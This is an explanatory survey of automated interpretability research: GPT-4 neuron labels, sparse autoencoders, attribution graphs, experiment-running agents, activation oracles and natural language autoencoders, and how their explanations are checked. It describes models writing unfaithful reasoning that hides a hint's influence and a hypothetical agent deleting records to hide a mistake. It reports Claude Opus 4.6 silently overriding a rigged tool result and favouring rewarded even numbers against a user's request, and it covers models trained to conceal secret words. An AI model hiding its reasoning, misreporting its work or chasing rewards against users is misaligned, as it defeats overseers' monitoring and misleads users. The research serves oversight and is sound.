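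Steerling-8B also needed an interpreting tool. A language model first tagged 44 million passages, producing about 500 million tags, and further processing reduced these to more than 33,000 named concepts. Another program then used the concepts to label over a trillion tokens of training text. To check a sample of the names, the developers asked people to rate how well different names fitted words typical of a concept. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. So programs can do this work well, and people can check some of it before training begins, but the model's users still rely on a vocabulary that a program wrote.

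### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. The text can be part of the computation, because a model uses the words it has already written to produce the next ones. If it writes down a subtotal, the final sum may depend on that subtotal.

But ordinary training does not ensure that the text describes how the model reaches its answer. Madsen and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 on this problem. A model may write a sound argument for a correct answer that it reached in some other way, or it may write a confabulation, an argument that is plausible but false.

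Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. If a model consistently chooses C without the note and B with it, the note affected its choice. But its written reasoning might argue for B entirely from the facts and never mention the professor. A reader would find the argument convincing but not learn why the answer changed. People can discover the note's effect by running the model with and without it, but only if they suspect that the note matters.

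Some of a model's steps may not appear in its text, so someone who read only the answer would miss them. Arora and colleagues examined how a version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that a city is in, as in going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small groups of neurons that represented the step from city to state, and changing the activity of such neurons could change the model's answer.

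Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. If a model writes that it will delete records to hide a mistake, its operator has good reason to stop it, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the records are safe. An operator with thousands of agents would also need a program to read most of the text.

### Testing without looking inside

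People can also test what a model does without looking inside it, which is often enough to predict how it will behave in familiar conditions. Large tests usually need programs to run them and score the results, but those programs only have to measure the model's behavior.

Tests are less helpful for finding out why a model does something. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with the same accuracy can work very differently inside. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula to the program's outputs, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that the formula could reproduce the outputs without using the same information as COMPAS. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may use only those two and still produce scores that look as if they depend on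 race.

This matters when conditions change. Suppose one program predicts re-arrest from a person's past arrests and another from their neighbourhood, and the two agree on every case in a test. If the police begin to patrol different neighbourhoods, the programs' predictions may differ, and the test does not show which program to trust.

Knowing how a model works can also show people what to test. Gao and colleagues studied how one of their sparse models decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. They found that it detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens would have an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close it with two brackets. If the list grew to 40 tokens, the average would fall to 0.05, and the model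 would wrongly use one.

Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the model failed as they had predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A tester could have found it by chance, but the researchers knew where to look because they had spent about a day reading a circuit that a program had found.

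## How does one program explain another?

A program can learn to recognise cats from photographs that people have labelled, but researchers usually have no correct answers for training a program to explain the inside of a language model, because nobody knows what most of the model's parts do. They therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by checking whether an explanation allows another program to predict a neuron's activity or rebuild an activation. The choice of test matters because an explanation can pass and still be wrong about anything the test does not measure.

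### Labelling one neuron at a time

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older one. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and recorded how active each neuron was at every token. GPT-4 then received the 20 passages that activated a neuron most and wrote a short label, such as "mentions of rain". In a separate step, GPT-4 simulated the neuron. It was given the label and some text, but not the neuron's real activity, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. GPT-4 works from written instructions, so no model has to be trained for this.

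The label's score is the correlation between the neuron's predicted and real activity. Suppose the text is "Heavy rain spoiled lunch" and GPT-4 has proposed two labels for that neuron.

| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "rain" | Predicted from "nouns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| spoiled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The calculation starts by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The real activities average 2, so they become 0, 4, −2 and −2. The predictions from "rain" also average 2 and become −2, 6, −2 and −2. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0 + 24 + 4 + 4 = 32. The squared entries of the two lists add up to 24 and 48, so the score is 32/√(24 × 48), or 0.94. The same steps give "nouns" a score of 16/√(24 × 64), or 0.41.

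A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activity. They do not have to equal it, so predictions of 1, 3, 0 and 0 would also score 1. The label "rain" scores 0.94 even though it misses the neuron's response to "Heavy", so an incomplete label can still score high.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the label captures what the neuron does in the model. Bills and colleagues tested this more directly with ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how much GPT-2 XL's output changes. It then compares this change with the change from substituting the neuron's average activity. If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. This test takes much more computation, so the researchers mostly used correlation.

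Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8. This is partly because GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. But many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and no short label can describe those accurately.

Bills and colleagues got much better scores when they labelled directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons. They started with random directions and gradually adjusted each one to raise its label's score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, directions found this way in one layer scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because this method selects directions that are easy to label, the high scores do not show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

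### Finding the parts to label

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without using labels at all. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write this as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed starting point, each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active. An encoder calculates the strengths as f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned numbers and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder adds up the directions to rebuild the activation.

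Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = (squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term rewards accurate copying. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and the researchers choose its weight, λ.

The pentagon of topics from the previous section shows what the penalty does. Text about rain produced the activation (1, 0). A dictionary that holds the five topic directions can rebuild this activation exactly from rain at a strength of 1, or from tax and soup at 1.62 each, because their vertical parts cancel. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours rain.

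In a layer this crowded, the penalty can also favour the wrong answer. A text about rain and chess produced (0.19, 0.59), which is the sum of rain and chess at a strength of 1 each. Tax alone, at a strength of 0.62, gives the same two numbers with a smaller penalty, so the loss is lower for the same false reading of tax as before. Such errors are rare only if texts seldom combine topics.

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and found that more training data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They set the number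 of active features directly instead of relying on a penalty.

### Labels by the million

The autoencoder outputs a list of directions and strengths, but the directions still need labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline to write these labels in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and collected the places where each direction, or feature, was active. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked, and it wrote a label. The estimated cost was $200 per million labels.

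The labels depend on which excerpts the program picks. If it uses only the strongest examples, it tends to write a precise label that fails on weaker ones, but if it uses examples from the whole range, the label may be too broad to mean much. A feature that depends on a long stretch of text may also get a poor label, because a 32-token excerpt does not show the pattern.

Scoring a label costs far more than writing it if a simulator has to predict the feature's activity at every token. Paulo and colleagues therefore used a simpler test. A feature is inactive at almost every token, so a good label mainly has to separate the texts that activate it from those that don't. The table gives their estimated cost of scoring 100,000 labels on 100 excerpts each, using Llama 3.1 70B in all but the first row.

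| Method | What the scoring program does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers and compares them | $50 |
| Detection | Picks the excerpts that should activate the feature | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the right tokens are marked | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | Predicts the activity at every token in one pass | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | Predicts the activity at each token separately | $18,700 |

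Detection and fuzzing can give the same label different scores. If a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, the label "the word bank" may score well on fuzzing, because the marked token is right, but badly on detection when the excerpts include some about banks that lend money. Even scoring labels by detection costs nearly 30 times as much as writing them. Still, the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling the 1.5 million features of a GPT-2 dictionary would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

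Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. They suggest labelling such features by intervention. One program strengthens the feature while the model writes, and a second measures how much easier it becomes to guess the label from the resulting text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a label is sometimes poor because the program based it on the texts that activate the feature instead of the feature's effects.

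### Tracing the steps to an answer

A label describes when a feature is active, but an answer depends on many features influencing one another across many layers. An attribution graph maps those influences for one prompt and one output. Each point is a feature at a particular token, and each arrow has a number showing how much one feature raised or lowered another feature's activity or the output's score.

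Superposition makes this map hard to draw for the original model. Researchers can instead build a replacement model, in which a more readable network called a transcoder replaces each layer's block of neurons. While a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, a transcoder learns to produce the block's output from the same input. Its loss has the same two parts as before, an error term and a penalty on active features, so it approximates the block's output using only a few features at a time.

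The transcoder never imitates the block exactly. Suppose the block adds 5 to a number and the transcoder adds only 4.6. For the prompt under study, the program adds the missing 0.4 as a fixed correction, so the replacement model gives the same output as the original. The program also keeps constant how much each token draws on earlier tokens, using the values from the original model. One feature's direct influence on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. The program calculates these influences, follows them back from the output and drops the small ones.

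In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to investigate an odd response from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

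Their graph used features from a sparse autoencoder and estimated each one's effect from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in a feature would shift an output. It showed that features for "ends in 91" became active while the model was processing the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result but influenced the answer less.

An example with invented numbers shows why the arrows matter. If "ends in 92" has a strength of 4 and adds 1 point to "492" per unit of strength, it contributes 4 points. If "ends in 91" has a strength of 3 but adds 2 points to "491" per unit, it contributes 6, so the model writes 491. Someone who saw only the labels and strengths would expect 492.

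Such a graph covers a single prompt, so a new question needs a new graph. A graph from a replacement model also cannot explain why the model drew more on one token than another, because the method fixes how tokens draw on one another. The fixed corrections have no labels. Researchers train the replacement once for each model, and after that the main resource they use is often their own time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the output of such tools as complex objects that trained researchers need to interpret carefully.

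### Agents that run experiments

A researcher who doubts a label can write new sentences, some that fit it and some that don't, and check which ones activate the feature. Programs can do this too. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example, MAIA, which studies neurons in image-processing networks. It can generate a picture, edit it and measure how a neuron's activity changes, then use the result to plan another experiment.

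*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system for language models. It starts with one or more candidate labels for a feature. For each label, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, and runs them all through the model. It scores the label on seven measures, such as whether another program can use it to sort activating from non-activating examples, and how far apart the two groups' activations are. The agent then looks at the label's weakest scores, proposes revised labels and tests those too. It stops when the best label no longer changes and new prompts produce no more counterexamples, or when it runs out of rounds.

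One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent's tests suggested that the feature responds to informal French, and every revised label mentioned informal French. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had several meanings. The agent therefore outputs one or more labels and a record of every test.

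Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each original label with the labels from up to four rounds of revision. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures do not show that a typical revised label is better than the original, although they conclude that revision improves labels. With four revisions, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good and ranked at random. The agent may still get better labels by choosing the best of five, provided that its seven measures are a good guide.

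With GPT-4o mini, the agent needed 13 calls to the language model, about three minutes and $0.0061 per feature. Writing a single label took seven seconds and $0.0002. For the 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the agent would cost about $207,000, compared with $6,800 for writing single labels. It would make more sense to use the agent only for features that someone has a reason to care about.

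A second part of the system helps people find those features. Given groups of prompts, for example in different languages, it uses statistical tests to find features that are much more active in one group than in the others. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran it on the neurons of one of OpenAI's sparse models, whose circuit for closing quotation marks researchers had traced by hand. In under two minutes, it found two of the four neurons that the researchers had identified in about a day. It missed one of the other two because that neuron responds to single and double quotation marks alike, so its activity did not differ enough between the two groups. People therefore still have to choose groups that differ in the right way.

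### Asking questions about an activation

While labels, graphs and agents break a model's state into parts, an activation oracle takes in whole activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by further training a copy of a language model. In one of their examples, the model under study has learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The researchers run this model on a prompt, then give its activations to the oracle with a question about the word.

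An oracle can take in an activation because a language model already turns every word of its input into a list of numbers. Karvonen and colleagues put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the placeholder's own list of numbers h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 2) has length 2, so the formula scales it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which gives (3, 9). An activation of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes.

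Training used about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answered questions about the other model's instructions, such as what tone to take. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Researchers can make as many examples of this last type as they like from any text. Training had the usual objective of making the right next token more likely.

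The oracle was not trained on activations from any model with a secret, but it named the secret word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals did so 4% of the time. Training the oracle takes ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights. Answering a question then takes about as much computation as it does for an ordinary chatbot.

Since most of the training answers are facts about the surrounding text, an oracle can do well by using the activation to guess the text and then answering from its guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this text inversion. An oracle that does this may answer correctly without telling a person anything they couldn't learn by reading the prompt.

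To discourage this, they used another language model to split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The oracle had to answer from the activations of the first half, so it did better if it could infer where the reasoning was heading. On the researchers' own benchmark, this change raised the oracle's score, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles still make things up quite often.

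### Turning an activation into text and back

People who use an oracle have to know what to ask, and a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents a user as Russian might answer yes because that is plausible. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is not given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study, leaving the original unchanged. The first copy, the activation verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The second, the activation reconstructor, is meant to reproduce the original activation from that description alone.

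The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor is the same network cut off at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a final learned step turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction. If h is the original activation and z is the description, training lowers the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. This is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder has a similar goal, but it has to express the activation as a list of feature strengths, while an NLA has to express it in words.

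To make the distance easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the mean activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The fraction of variance explained is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

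This objective does not require the description to make sense. The two copies could develop a private code in which a string of gibberish stands for a particular activation, and the reconstruction would be just as good. The verbaliser also cannot at first interpret an activation from the middle of the network, and if it starts as a plain copy of the model, it writes nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with both problems by giving the NLA a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then describes what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at that point to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

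The main training uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions earn higher rewards. The reconstructor is trained to recover the original activation from the same descriptions. This brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty based on a measure called KL divergence grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from those of a reference version, which discourages it from drifting into a private code.

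Some early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving. With the warm start, the researchers could paraphrase the descriptions, shuffle their points or translate them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still got steadily worse during training, and the researchers think enough further training would probably turn the descriptions into a code.

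The warm start also introduces unknown biases, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The NLA learns how to describe activations from guesses by another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, about what a model would be processing. Descriptions that sound like a train of thought may get some of that style from Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet about someone who sees a carrot. The first line ends in "grab it", and the model usually ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the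 added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

This is good evidence that the word "rabbit" in the description matched something the model was using. But the change worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd. The same description mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers advise people to look for themes that recur over several tokens and to confirm them with other methods. With the rigged tool, they got the idea of a precalculated answer from an NLA and then checked it with the attribution graph.

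An NLA takes much more computation than an oracle. For a model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation produces about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, so users have to choose which parts to examine.

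### Does a model explain itself best?

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and so did the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting from a copy matters. They used standard methods to produce explanations of a target model, then trained several other models to give the same explanations. In one task, the explainer received a feature of Llama 3.1 8B and had to write its label. The table shows four explainers' scores out of 100. The last column gives their scores for describing whole activations, which they were not trained to do.

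| Explainer | Match with the known label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (much larger) | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B (another company's model) | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The copy did better than the unrelated model on every measure. It also did much better than the far larger Llama 3.1 70B on whole activations, though they tied on the simulation score for features. But the previous version of the model did as well as the copy, so an explainer does not have to be identical to its target.

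Li and colleagues think the copy does better because its activations are more similar to the target's. The larger model uses longer lists of numbers, so it needs an extra step to translate the target's activations into its own. When the researchers trained this step in advance to align the two sets of activations, the larger model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. A copy needs no translation, which would explain its advantage without assuming that a model can observe itself in some special way.

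In the other two tasks, the explainer had to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3 8B. In one, the researchers replaced an activation with one from a different sentence, and the explainer predicted whether the output would change and what it would become. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B got both parts right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicted what would happen without the hint. The copy was right in 83% of cases and Llama in 58%.

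These two tasks provide stronger evidence than the labels do because their correct answers come from experiments rather than from another program's descriptions. Before training, Qwen3 8B was right only 5% of the time on the activation task and 9% on the hint task, so a model needs training to explain its own computations. After training, the explainer is a modified copy of the model that describes the unmodified original.

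The training takes little data. Trained on 0.8% of the labelled features, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. A developer that often releases new models could label a small sample of each one's features by a slower method and train a copy to label the rest. But the copy would learn any systematic mistakes in that sample, and it would start with any faults in the original model.

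## How can anyone tell whether a machine-written explanation is true?

An explanation of a model's internals is a claim that some part of the model does a particular job. The most direct way to check the claim is to change that part, which researchers call an intervention. If the claim is true, it should let someone predict how the output will change. The tests described in the previous section use fewer resources but leave the part unchanged.

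### Changing the state

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced the answer with an attribution graph, using a replacement model of the kind described in *Circuit Tracing*. The graph showed that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital, but a model that had memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together might also represent Texas along the way. The researchers therefore replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

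Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use this experiment as their benchmark because it could have refuted the explanation. If the Texas feature had played no part, the model would probably have kept answering "Austin". They caution that the features belong to the replacement model and may not match anything in the original. However, the researchers observed the effect in the original model's output, so a misleading replacement would tend to predict changes that don't appear there.

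Making the graph for this one prompt took a great deal of human effort, on top of the computing power for training the replacement. At an hour per prompt, one person could check about 2,000 answers in a working year, but people use a production model billions of times a day.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes interventions easier because people can specify the change by editing a sentence. In the rhyme experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, and the edit worked about half the time. To get rid of "rabbit" altogether, they had to add a vector at least half as long as the activation, and even then fewer than 80% of the lines ended with "mouse" or "house".

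They also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, but this did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyming plan. It is therefore hard to tell whether an intervention failed because the explanation was wrong or because the researchers changed the wrong layer.

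The rhyme experiment may have worked simply because text that mentions a mouse pushes the model towards the word "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description of the activation at one token of the instructions, then added the resulting difference to that activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

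### How often the descriptions are wrong

Many claims in an NLA's description are about the text the model was processing, so anyone can check them by reading that text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

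One test used a language model to split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and compare each claim with the source text. A second test measured how useful the descriptions were by having a judge, who saw only the description, pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Right continuation picked |
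|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can do badly on the first test and well on the second because a wrong detail may still be informative. Someone who reads three invented names learns that the text is about to give a person's real name, and perhaps that it sounds like "Gellell". The error rates may also include correct claims, because a claim counts as "unsupported" if the source text doesn't state or imply it, even if it correctly describes what the model expects next.

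Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs' claims about a text's theme were true more often than their claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA got the subject right but cited a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

Better reconstruction does not seem to make the explanations more truthful. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three other models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved.

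Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, a reconstructor that guesses (1, 0) has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. The true description "horizontal" rules out the last two possibilities, but the remaining errors, 0 and 4, still average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, so the description receives no reward even though it halves the possibilities. Lek and colleagues propose a training method that rewards such information, and in their tests it slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

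A more obvious remedy is to penalise false claims directly, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a language model as the judge. Applying the penalty briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but applying it throughout made the descriptions vague. One source text described an event for students of Korean with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Loyola in Chicago, while the penalised one described an academic event in a "likely university setting". The second description is more accurate but gives an investigator less information, so a low error rate means little without a measure of how specific the claims are.

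### Oracles that guess and oracles that miss

Karvonen and colleagues found that their activation oracles could name secret words, and present this as evidence that oracles can find things far outside their training data. Other researchers had less success with the same publicly released oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confident falsehoods when the researchers pressed for specifics. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, a shortcut in which the oracle guesses the nearby text. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in such tests were too generic to check, and an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is.

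One way to estimate certainty is to ask the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues collected ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed on it. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, an investigator would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones, and no answer to the other 806.

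Agreement between explaining programs is weaker evidence if the programs make the same mistakes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use agreement among three such programs to find labels that people should inspect. They warn that this agreement may reflect shared biases, so their system also compares three kinds of score and has people label some of the features.

An oracle can also learn to miss what an investigator wants to find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hint at secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying them. They then compared how often three kinds of oracle named the exact word. An oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret word, did so 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same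 secret word.

These figures come from models trained only on the game, in its cooperative form. For models trained to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller. But the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect from a specialist. A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but failed to put it into words, possibly because the word was present in every training example and so never helped it tell one answer from another.

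This is a practical problem for anyone who suspects that a model has a hidden trait. An oracle trained on that model may learn to ignore the trait if it is always present. Training the oracle on an earlier version without the trait should work better, if such a version exists.

### A high score without reading the explanation

The standard tests of labels for single features can be easier to pass than they appear. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, which tests whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit a label. The runs covered 500 features of the small language model GPT-2.

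The program that prepared the test had cut each excerpt to 17 tokens around the feature's peak activation. In 91.3% of the excerpts that activated the feature, the peak was therefore on the ninth token, and the program marked it. In the other excerpts it marked different tokens. Chen found that a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label, scored 97.9% in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating excerpts. Language models given the labels scored 83.8%.

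The stored runs did not include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts had been in random places instead, the rule would have scored 88.0%. But a rule that only counts the marks, wherever they are, scored 96.9%.

Chen found a similar shortcut in the data that OpenAI released with GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The list of texts for each neuron starts with the five that activate it most. Predicting that the neuron is active throughout those five and inactive everywhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 with its real activity, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160.

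A label's score is weak evidence for the label if a rule that ignores the label scores higher. But none of this shows that the judges used the shortcuts. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts. In the fuzzing runs that Chen could check, the judges rarely followed the ninth-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such excerpts per judge. Chen also did not show that the shortcuts had put good labels below bad ones.

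A simple control is to score each feature using another feature's label. Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, so that the peak could fall anywhere, and had a commercial scoring model predict the features' activity. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so on this data the score depended on the labels' content.

### Identifying a state and describing it

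Šekrst and Geld's main objection to NLAs concerns what reconstruction can test in principle, so better data would not answer it. They argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did that night.

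The description in the main example has two parts. The first identifies a state by the words it is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second interprets that state as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, someone could delete the second part without lowering the score. They could also replace it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation, and a false claim might change it no more than a true one.

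In the four-word network from the first section, the activation for "awful" is (4, 5), which gives a score of 4 − 5 = −1, a complaint. Suppose a description reads "the word 'awful', which the network treats as praise". A reconstructor that has learned to return (4, 5) whenever a description contains "awful" will rebuild the activation perfectly from this false explanation. An intervention that replaces (4, 5) with the activation for "great" would expose the mistake, because it raises the score from −1 to 3. The score should hardly change if the network already treats "awful" as praise.

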